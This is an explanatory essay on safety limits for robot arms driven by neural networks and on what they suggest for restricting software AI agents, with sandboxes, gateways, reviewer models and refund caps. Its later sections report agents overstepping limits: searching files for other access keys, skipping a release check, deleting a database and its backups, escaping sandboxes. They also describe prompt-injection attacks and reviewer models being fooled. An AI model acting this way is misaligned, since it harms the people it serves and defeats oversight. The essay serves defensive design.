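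If a worker at the gearbox bench twice asks such a robot to fetch a cover, it may take two different routes because a screwdriver has moved in between. Nobody can measure the contact force on every possible route, and retraining the network may change all the routes at once. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, warns that robots driven by language may also misread an instruction or confidently carry out a plan that breaks an unstated safety rule.

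The safety functions can still hold, because they run separately from whatever commands the arm. DGUV already requires a test at the worst speed they allow. That test also covers an arm controlled by a neural network, as long as the tester measures the worst points the arm can reach instead of the points on a planned path. But the arm has to move slowly wherever it could trap a hand, at about 0.22 metres per second for the earlier 5.5-kilogram example. Researchers have therefore looked for limits that tighten only when a person is at risk.

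### A filter that always keeps a way to stop

Thumm and colleagues designed their framework, SARA shield, for robots whose movements nobody knows in advance. It sits between the controller and the arm. On their test robot it ran about 167 times a second, and each time it did the following:

1. It planned the next instant of the proposed movement and added a braking manoeuvre along the same path, ending at a standstill.
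2. It calculated the space that the arm could occupy before stopping, and the space that each part of the person's body could reach in that time at up to 1.6 metres per second in any direction.
3. If the two spaces did not overlap, it approved the movement.
4. If they did overlap, it checked whether the arm could trap the body part. It could rule this out if, for example, the gap between the arm and the table stayed wider than the body part.
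5. It then compared the arm's kinetic energy, the energy of its motion, with a limit for that body part, type of contact and tool shape.
6. If the energy was low enough, the arm carried out the next instant of the movement. Otherwise it carried out the braking manoeuvre approved in an earlier cycle.

If the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, the worker's hand could by then be anywhere within 32 centimetres of its last measured position, plus an allowance for measurement error and delay. The arm can keep moving at full speed as long as it stays outside that region.

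The safety proof does not depend on how the controller works, so it could be a neural network, a faulty program or a random number generator. The arm starts from a standstill, which counts as safe, and begins a movement only if the filter has already approved a way to end it.

The researchers tested the energy limits on a Schunk arm. It struck a force gauge five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 contacts exceeded its force limit. They also drove the arm into a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kilograms, which never swung away with more energy than the filter allowed. The pendulum result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a pendulum receives only part of the arm's energy unless the collision is perfectly elastic and the masses match.

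The tests also left out two things that would matter in a factory. The researchers entered the body part's position by hand for the gauge tests, so those tests did not check whether the system could find a person. The robot followed a preset pick-and-place path in the efficiency comparisons, so the published results do not show how often the filter would interrupt a learned controller.

### What the proof takes for granted

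The proof holds only if the filter has the person's position to within a fixed error, the location of any surfaces where someone could get trapped, and the shape of whatever the arm is holding. It also assumes that nobody adds to the speed of a collision by moving towards the arm. If an arm moving at 0.2 metres per second meets a hand coming towards it at 0.5, the collision has about 12 times the energy that the filter allowed for.

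SARA shield has separate energy limits for blunt and sharp shapes. These are some of them, in joules:

| Body part | Blunt surface | Edge, body part trapped | Edge, body part free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

At the contact point used in the pendulum test, the arm's effective mass was about 4.3 kilograms. At that mass, the limit for blunt contact with a hand allows a speed of roughly 0.48 metres per second, and the limit for an edge striking a trapped hand allows 0.10. If a learned controller picks up a metal bracket while the filter is still set for a padded gripper, the arm could strike a trapped hand with about 25 times the permitted energy.

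The limits themselves are also uncertain. The sharp-tool values come from injury experiments on substitutes for human tissue, and the researchers assume that human skin behaves like animal dew claws. The blunt limit for a trapped hand corresponds to about 271 newtons, which is close to the standard's impact limit and almost twice its clamping limit. It therefore relies on the same unproven assumption about trapped hands as DGUV's test procedure.

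The filter also needs an accurate model of the robot, because it calculates the arm's energy from the arm's mass. If the arm picks up a two-kilogram part that nobody has entered into the system, it carries about 47% more energy than the filter calculates. This is a bigger problem for a learned controller, which may pick up objects that nobody has weighed.

### Replacing motion capture with cameras

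The original filter located people with a laboratory motion-tracking system. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) replaced that system with cameras and neural networks that estimate the positions of a person's joints and predict them over the next 0.4 seconds.

Such predictions are sometimes wrong, so the researchers put a sphere around each predicted joint. To choose its size, they compared predictions with recorded movements and enlarged the spheres until they contained the true position in 99.99% of cases. This technique, called conformal prediction, guarantees that rate only if new movements resemble the recorded ones, so the system also checks for unfamiliar images and movements and falls back on earlier predictions when it finds them.

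The researchers then estimated how often an error would lead to a collision, using recorded human movements and a simulated robot path:

| How the system predicts the person's position | Median volume of the region (m³) | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard's assumption of 2 m/s in any direction | 0.686 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neural network with calibrated spheres | 0.090 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
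| Neural network without calibration | 0.011 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The calibrated network keeps a much smaller region clear, so the arm can work closer to people. Its failure bound is just under the limit of 10⁻⁶ for performance level d, but about twice the 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ that KEBA's specialists gave as one way to meet the new robot standard. Without calibration, the same network's bound is about 17,000 times higher.

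The calibrated figure also comes from an easy case. The test movements came from one person, and the simulation put that person in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. Someone who assembles parts beside the arm all day would be in its path far longer, and the failure rate would probably rise roughly in proportion to that time.

In every test on a real Franka arm, the robot stopped before the operator could reach it. But each prediction took a median of 66 milliseconds, while the camera produced an image every 40 milliseconds, and the researchers list real-time guarantees as future work. They also state that a low failure rate is not enough for certification. The system has a single channel, so on its own it cannot meet category 3, the design that Universal Robots' safety functions use.

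### An energy budget that the controller cannot overdraw

An energy tank limits the arm without predicting the person's movements. The tank is a number in the control software that represents the energy the controller may still put into the arm. At each step, the software subtracts the energy used, which is the force of the push times the distance it covers. If a command would use more energy than remains, the software scales it down. For example, if 1.6 joules remain and the controller commands a push of 40 newtons over five centimetres, which would use 2 joules, the software reduces the push to 32 newtons.

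Benzi and colleagues used an energy tank to apply the limits in ISO/TS 15066 to a simulated KUKA arm. The tank made 1.6 joules available while a person's chest was the nearest body part, and 2.5 joules when the shoulder became nearest. In their design, energy returns to the tank as the arm slows, so the arm's kinetic energy can never exceed the amount available.

The arm stayed within both limits and often moved faster than the standard's speed formula allows, which the researchers took as evidence that the formula is too cautious. But the comparison is unfair. They calculated the speed limit for the chest from the clamping force of 140 newtons, which corresponds to 0.39 joules at the chest's stiffness, while the tank's 1.6 joules correspond to the impact limit of 280 newtons. The tank therefore had four times the energy, which alone would double the permitted speed.

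They also report a more convincing result, in which the arm at one point reached its energy limit while its tool was moving below the speed limit, because other parts of the arm were moving too. Capping tool speed alone therefore does not cap the arm's energy, which is a good reason for cobots to also monitor the elbow and the momentum of the whole arm.

The simulation only switched from a tight limit to a looser one. Switching to a tighter limit, such as from shoulder to chest, would be harder, because the arm might already have more energy than the new limit allows and would need time to slow down. Benzi and colleagues leave a formal proof of safety during switching to future work. Their equations also assume that something else cancels the arm's weight, which requires an accurate model of the arm and its load.

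### Energy tanks with reinforcement learning

A tank can also limit a network that somebody else has trained. In *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023) took an existing network that opened a door with a simulated Franka arm. They measured the most energy it used in 100 normal runs and filled the tank with that amount. When an outside force disturbed the arm, the tank cut the network off once that energy ran out, whereas without a tank the network kept spending energy with no limit.

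They also trained a network to swing a simulated pendulum upright with the tank already in place. It learned more slowly than a network without a tank, but reached the same score and used less energy. During training, the network without a tank used up to almost 50 times as much energy.

The tank's size determines whether it protects anyone. A tank makes the robot "passive", which means roughly that it cannot produce unlimited energy and stays stable when it touches something. A robot with a million-joule tank is also passive, but the tank would almost never intervene. Even a tank sized for the job may hold too much. If opening a door takes 20 joules, a controller could release most of that in one burst, when the limit for the chest is 1.6 joules. In their 2026 review, Zanella and colleagues therefore criticise the common belief that a passive robot is safe and argue that power, the rate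 at which the robot delivers energy, needs its own cap.

Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, tested both kinds of cap on a real Franka arm. The arm pushed small boxes across a table and slid a plastic rod through a metre-long maze, guided only by touch. In the maze, they compared a network that planned smooth paths with one that chose a new velocity at every step, both under the same power limit:

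| Result in the maze | Smooth paths | New velocity at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 89% | 60% |
| Force exceeded only 5% of the time (N) | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| Time spent above the power limit | 2.3% | 3.1% |

The researchers write that the tank reliably enforced the power budget, but their figures show both networks exceeding it. A likely reason is that the software scaled commands by the force it expected to apply, while the researchers measured the force at the robot's wrist, which friction and sticking also affected. The arm did not touch anyone in these tests.

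The tank also intervened so often that it made the step-by-step network hesitant. The researchers did not run either network through the maze without a tank, so the results do not show how much the tank reduced performance. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, compared more combinations in a similar maze. A network trained without energy limits easily broke them when deployed, even though it had done well in training. Training a network to respect the limits made it use energy more efficiently but did not guarantee that it would stay within them. A filter gave that guarantee but could disrupt the network's plan and reduce its performance, so they recommend using both the training and the filter.

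### Filters on robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models are harder to test because they handle many tasks. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a filter that checks these models' movements for collisions. A real robot learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way, and was then tested with an obstacle added. It completed the task without touching the obstacle in all 20 runs with the filter and in none of 20 runs without it. Still, 20 successes in 20 runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

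On a collision-avoidance benchmark, one model's violation rate fell from 42.0% with an earlier filter to 17.2% with this one. Another model's rate fell from 44.8% to 26.1%. Even the lower rates are far too high for a system that people would rely on for protection.

Other methods have narrower guarantees or none. *X-Safe* (2026) gives a probabilistic guarantee against collisions, but only in surroundings that hardly move, so it does not cover a worker reaching across the bench. *ShieldVLA* (2026) changes the robot's model during training. A second network estimates whether the robot can still avoid breaking a safety rule. If the robot cannot, training switches from completing the task to recovering. This may make the robot safer, but it is not a capability restriction, because the method adds nothing outside the model to block a dangerous movement.

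### Harm that a gentle arm can still do

Force limits don't protect people from a hot casting or a blade, and an arm that stays within them can still injure someone by handing one over. In a cell with a fixed program, the integrator knows which objects the arm will pick up and can assess each one. A learned controller may have the arm pick up anything within reach, including a soldering iron that somebody left on the bench.

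Dropped loads have the same problem. A two-kilogram gearbox cover that falls one metre lands with about 20 joules of energy, roughly 40 times SARA shield's limit for a blunt blow to the hand. The cover reaches that limit after falling 2.5 centimetres. If the gripper needs power to stay closed, stopping the robot can cause the drop.

These hazards need their own restrictions. A builder can keep hot and sharp objects out of the arm's reach, fit a gripper that stays closed when the power fails, and use virtual planes to stop the arm from carrying loads above people. A temperature sensor could also block the gripper from closing on a hot part. Telling the network to be careful with hot objects may help, but only if it recognises them.

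### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

Most protections for robot arms work by stopping the arm, but a humanoid robot that loses power mid-step falls over. If it weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.8 metres above the floor, the fall releases about 470 joules, nearly 300 times the 1.6-joule limit for the chest. It could land on anyone within one body length of its feet.

Both enforcement designs have trouble with walking robots. SARA shield's proof requires that standing still is always safe, which isn't true for a walking robot in the middle of a stride. Thumm and colleagues name humanoids as future work. An energy tank that only runs down suits a single task, but walking needs a continuous supply of energy, as Zanella and Palli's group point out. A humanoid would probably need enough backup power to lower itself to the ground under control after a fault, and people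 would have to stay further away.

Research and standards have not caught up. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies. Most dealt with physical safety, including ways of coping with falls and hardware faults, while fewer addressed standards. In 2025, ISO was developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. ISO standards usually take about three years, so it is probably still a draft in late 2026.

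In August 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, covering safety among other subjects (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). But a government programme launched in June aims to have the capacity to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, two years before the standards are due. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) describes the same gap between deploying humanoids and proving they are safe. Until a standard for balancing robots exists, a factory that uses humanoids has good reason to keep people out of the area where a robot could fall.

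## What do the robot limits suggest for restricting software AI agents?

In an AI agent, a language model picks an action, a software tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next action. Like a robot arm steered by a neural network, the agent may take a series of actions that nobody has tested. Its developers therefore have to decide what it should be unable to do, whatever actions the model picks.

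### How developers restrict agents now

Codex, a coding agent made by OpenAI, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. OpenAI controls it in two layers. A sandbox, an isolated environment, limits what the agent can technically do, such as which folders it can change and whether it can reach the internet. An approval policy determines when it must stop and ask a person, such as before running a command outside the sandbox. On OpenAI's own machines, administrators set some of these limits, which employees cannot override, according to OpenAI (2026). There, the agent can contact approved web addresses but not blocked ones, and it needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

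An agent that serves customers also needs limits on its tools. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gateway that checks each of an agent's tool requests against written rules before the tool runs, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. A rule can depend on who is asking, which tool they want and what values they supply. Amazon's example is a rule that blocks every refund above $1,000. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how developers can also stack limits, placing a sandbox inside limits on files, network access, the number of requests and total spending.

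Many developers have a person oversee an agent's risky actions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, and having someone oversee large refunds, payments and order cancellations until the agent has proved reliable. Because people tire of approving actions, Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second AI model do much of the reviewing. Anthropic made its reviewer, "auto mode", the default for individual and team users of its coding agent, Claude Code (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI's Codex has a similar option called Auto-review.

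*The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 developers, found a similar mixture. Fifteen had fixed some of their agents' actions or responses in advance, eight had limited the agents' tools, seven had made users confirm or revise the agents' actions, and five had given the agents easier goals.

Only some of these measures are capability restrictions. A sandbox or gateway rule applies whatever the model decides to do, but the model can disregard an instruction in its prompt. A separate reviewing model makes harm less likely but does not put a bound on it, because the reviewer can misjudge an action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. The researchers do not expect this kind of system to give firm guarantees.

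### Who has compared agents with machines

Several authors have already compared agents to machinery. In *Agents are power tools*, Peli de Halleux likens an agent to a chainsaw. He considers a workflow built around agents more like a stationary saw in a mill, because somebody has defined its setup and motion in advance.

The *Functional-Safety Framing* of ANNIE, a small software project, borrows the categories of ISO 13849-1, the machine-safety standard that defines the performance levels used for robots. It places a language model connected directly to tools in the lowest categories, because one wrong output defeats the safeguard. In ANNIE's version of category 3, the language model proposes an action and a rule-based program must approve it first. By its own account, ANNIE is uncertified and publishes no failure rates.

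This mapping overstates the similarity. In a cobot's category 3 design, both channels check the limit. ANNIE counts the language model as one of its two channels, but the model is what the limit is meant to restrict, so no safeguard remains if the rule-based program fails. An equivalent design would need two independent checks, such as one rule at the gateway and another in the payment system.

*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, separates the two fields more sharply. For cobots, it lists force and pressure limits among the main safety methods, and collision and clamping among the typical risks. For AI-driven robots, the main methods include aligning the system with human values and monitoring it while it runs, and the typical risks include jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its restrictions. Whether the robot limits are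 useful for software agents therefore depends on which of their features also apply to software.

### A limit outside the model

The separation between a cobot's safety functions and its task program is the feature that applies best to software agents. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, AWS engineer Marc Brooker (2026) argues for the same arrangement. He reasons that people want agents for their flexibility, and that a guarantee that relies on constraining what the model thinks undermines it. He would instead surround the agent with a fixed layer that controls which tools it can call and with what values, and block every other network route.

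Brooker works on the kind of product he recommends, but others without that interest have reached similar designs. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) treats an agent that runs laboratory instruments as a fallible operator. The agent chooses a routine and fills in values within set limits, ordinary code works out the detailed steps, and the instrument keeps its own safety interlocks. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, also favors boundaries built into the system, including boundaries between agents, over instructions in a prompt.

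The two classes of robot have rough counterparts among software agents. A gateway rule resembles the limit on a Class II robot, which could do harm if its limit were set wrongly. An agent that never holds the password to the payroll system is more like a Class I robot, which is too weak to do the harm. The guidance for scientific facilities favours the second arrangement where possible, keeping passwords and access keys inside the tool that needs them.

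Wrong settings are as dangerous for software agents as for cobots. AWS uses automated reasoning to flag rules that are too loose or can never apply, but if the owner types 5,000 instead of 500, the gateway will probably enforce 5,000.

### Assessing the job as well as the model

The same language model might look up opening hours at one company and issue refunds at another, so its safety depends on the application, as a robot arm's does. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) therefore rates what an agent can do separately from how much autonomy a particular deployment allows. In one of its cases, a system helps engineers make decisions about oil wells, where actions are largely irreversible and a wrong conclusion can endanger people. That deployment can keep the system's autonomy low however capable the model is.

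Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, show what such an assessment could involve. They adapted a hazard-analysis method used in fields such as aviation to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent has three tools, which list events, change them and send emails. In their example, a user books a clinic appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues about the change, but the email reveals the reason for the appointment. The harm comes from using the tools together, although none of them malfunctioned.

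Doshi and colleagues begin with the people affected and what each could lose. They then work out which behaviour could cause the loss, and turn the result into rules that something other than the agent enforces. In the calendar example, one rule keeps private event details out of emails to people who are not entitled to see them. Tests on a formal model of the system quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. The tests did not use a working product, covered only sequences of limited length, and assumed that every piece of data had a correct privacy label. The researchers also deliberately chose a narrow agent, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for one that might do anything.

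### Assuming the worst, and testing again

Some agent rules are designed for the worst case, as when a robot builder treats every unknown contact as a blow to the face. AWS's gateway refuses any request that no rule permits, and Doshi and colleagues propose asking the user when data might be personal.

The worst case is harder to plan for in software. A cobot arm's weight and monitored speed limit how hard it can hit, and a tester can measure its hardest blow. But if an agent has full access to a computer, a general-purpose command can do almost anything the computer can do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that filters that correct unsafe actions before they happen need to know how the surroundings will respond, and that the environments where language-model agents work don't meet this condition. Nobody can calculate everywhere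 an email might end up, the way the SARA shield filter can calculate everywhere a robot arm might reach before it stops. Developers can make the worst case easier to plan for by shrinking the environment. For example, an agent working on a copy of the files in a sandbox with no network connection can at most ruin that copy.

Like a robot cell, an agent needs new tests after a change, and its model, prompt, tools and rules can all change, sometimes without its owner doing anything. When Anthropic published test results for its own coding agent and OpenAI's, it noted that OpenAI had updated its reviewer the week before, which might change the results. A fixed gateway rule does not depend on the model, so it does not need retesting when the model changes. It needs a new check when somebody adds a tool, much as a cobot's limits do when somebody fits a new gripper.

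Retesting is quicker in software than on a factory floor. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's reviewing model and, after Anthropic strengthened it, tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Tests after a change therefore need to include cases that the earlier version handled correctly.

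### A refund agent, worked through

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer complaints and issue refunds. The owner caps each refund at $500 and total refunds at $5,000 a day, and requires a person to approve any refund above $100. The first limit resembles an example rule in Brooker's post that permits only refunds below $500. Now suppose planted instructions in a customer's message take over the agent, and the agent then pays out as much as the limits allow.

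With only the $500 cap, an agent that issues a refund every ten seconds could pay out $180,000 in an hour. The daily cap cuts this to $5,000 a day, so the total depends on how long the problem goes unnoticed: $35,000 if someone checks the accounts once a week, or $150,000 if they check every 30 days. If the count resets at midnight, the agent could pay out $5,000 just before and $5,000 just after, so a rolling 24-hour window is safer.

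Even with the approval threshold, the agent can reach the $5,000 daily cap by issuing fifty refunds of $100, which need no approval. Approval may not stop larger refunds either. In an Anthropic experiment, testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the shop's staff caught bad refunds at the same rate, the agent would need about 12 requests for $500 to get ten approved, which would also reach the cap. The owner could partly fix this with a separate cap of, say, $1,000 a day on refunds issued without approval.

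Brooker also suggests allowing one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. This stops the agent from splitting a $900 refund into two payments of $450, and it limits total refunds to what customers have paid.

| Limit | What it bounds | What slips through |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per refund | The size of one mistake | Any number of smaller refunds |
| $5,000 a day | The loss in one day | The same loss every day until someone notices |
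| Approval above $100 | The size of a refund that nobody sees | Fifty refunds of $100, and careless approvals |
| One refund per order, up to its price | The total, at what customers have paid | Refunds to customers who are not owed one |

The daily cap is easy to build wrongly. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that can keep a running total, but the total covers only one session, and the program that calls the gateway decides when a new session begins. If every customer chat opens its own session, the $5,000 cap applies to each chat, and 100 chats could pay out $500,000. Changing one of these rules also ends the open sessions. If the owner edits the cap after the agent has refunded $4,000, the next session starts from zero and can refund another $5,000. A total that counts only completed refunds may also miss one that is still in progress. The cap would be safer in the payment system,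 which handles every refund from every session.

The cap can also delay refunds to honest customers. If the shop normally makes 80 refunds a day averaging $40, it pays out $3,200 and rarely reaches the limit. After a holiday it might owe 200 refunds, or $8,000, and the last 75 customers would have to wait. The owner might raise the cap for that week and never lower it, just as a supervisor might speed up a cobot to meet a target.

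Some mistakes don't count toward a refund cap. The agent could refuse a refund that a customer is owed, quote a returns policy that doesn't exist, or send one customer's address to another.

### No pain threshold for software

Caps suit refunds because the harm is in dollars. For most other actions, no table links the action to the harm. OpenAI's guide bases its risk ratings on whether a tool can change data, whether its actions are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. These are sensible criteria, but applying them takes judgement. For its study of real coding sessions, Anthropic had a model grade harm from 0 to 10, with 7 for deleting rows from a live database and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The scale ranks harms, but nobody has measured where serious loss begins on it, the way researchers measured how hard a plunger can press before it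 hurts.

The harm can also depend on facts that do not appear in the action. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one may be a leak. Anthropic's reviewer now checks whether the destination is public before the agent sends anything.

Laboratories also disagree about the pain limits, but they can repeat each other's measurements and find out why. In software, developers can count some things, such as emails sent, records read and files deleted. Caps on these are worth having, but the counts are only loosely related to harm. A limit of 20 emails an hour would not prevent a leak if the first email had the customer database attached.

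### Effects that add up and spread

Individually permitted actions can add up to something the owner would not permit. Doshi and colleagues describe a case on the code-hosting service GitHub where planted instructions made an agent read private files and then publish them. A rule that checked each step alone might have allowed both, since agents often have good reasons to read private files and to publish code. To block the combination, a rule has to track where the data came from.

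Harmful contact with a cobot usually affects one person and ends when the arm moves away. But if an agent leaks a file, people can keep copying it, and cutting off the agent does not bring it back. If a thousand shops run the same agent with the same faulty rule, one planted message could exploit that rule at all of them.

AI agents are also harder to stop. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez compares them with escalators, process plants and railways. An escalator has a visible hazard and a red button that anyone may press. Control over an agent may be divided among several organisations, so stopping it at one point can leave the activity running elsewhere. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents of AI harm that Perez analysed, nobody stopped the system. When the system was an agent, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop it, more than the legal authority. Language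 models classified the incidents. The collection also probably omits cases that someone stopped before any harm occurred, so the 80% may overstate how often stopping fails.

Perez also surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies when a system may resume. Robot standards go further by requiring a deliberate restart. Restarting an agent needs similar care, because the agent may have stopped after sending a refund but before marking the order as refunded.

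### An agent can look for another way

Unlike a robot arm running a stored program, a coding agent sometimes looks for gaps in its limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that met a login error and began searching through files for other access keys. Another failed a check before a software release and tried again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeagerness to complete the user's task, not to hostile aims, but the damage can still be severe. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task and ended up deleting a company's database and all its backups.

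Newer models may be less prone to escaping sandboxes. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos 5.2 model showed a lower tendency to do so in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

Searching for alternatives is hard to forbid because it is often useful. When Anthropic's reviewer blocks an action, the agent may look for a safer one, and the system stops it only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This also gives a harmful action several chances to get through. The reviewer missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, and if each attempt had a separate 7% chance, at least one of three would succeed about 20% of the time. Attempts at the same thing are probably not independent, and Anthropic warns that 7% does not describe ordinary use, but the calculation shows why a limit that usually works is weaker against an agent that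 can keep trying.

A fixed $500 cap blocks a $600 refund however many times an agent tries. The agent may still find an uncapped route, such as a tool that issues store credit. The owner therefore has to look for such routes and, as with hazards in a robot cell, cannot be sure of finding them all.

### What the restrictions cost

Zanella and colleagues remark that a robot is safe if it stays switched off. An agent with no tools would be just as safe and just as useless. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that narrowing an agent's scope makes it far less general-purpose, and recommends doing so for straightforward work such as processing claims or handling refund disputes. Narrowing the scope is a greater loss for a programmer who wants one agent for everything.

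Asking a person to approve each step gives little protection for the effort it takes. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. In its experiment, researchers gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers had none of their own code at stake, so programmers doing real work may be more careful.

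In practice, however, many programmers turn off the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run nearly any program. German workers bypassed machine guards for much the same reason, because the guards obstructed their work.

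A well-placed boundary can interfere much less with an agent's work. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of every 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. Of the other 720, the reviewing model approves 713 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way in four of the refused cases, so only three actions in 10,000 interrupt the user. The agent can have this freedom because the sandbox limits what its mistakes can affect. Similarly, a cobot may move faster once the builder has removed the surfaces where it could trap a hand.

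Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability must be configured and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. This upkeep is the best argument for a reviewing model, which can judge cases that nobody wrote a rule for. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. However, keen early users may have been more productive anyway, and Anthropic sells the product.

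A reviewing model that blocks 89% of dangerous commands still misses one in nine. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, it missed 17%. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems. It makes sense to use a reviewing model for the many small decisions and to put fixed limits on the few actions that are irreversible or easy to count, such as deleting backups or paying out money.

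That would also leave fewer questions for people, who may then answer them with more care. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably just bad, but the gap suggests that people still read what they are asked to approve when the question is worth their time.
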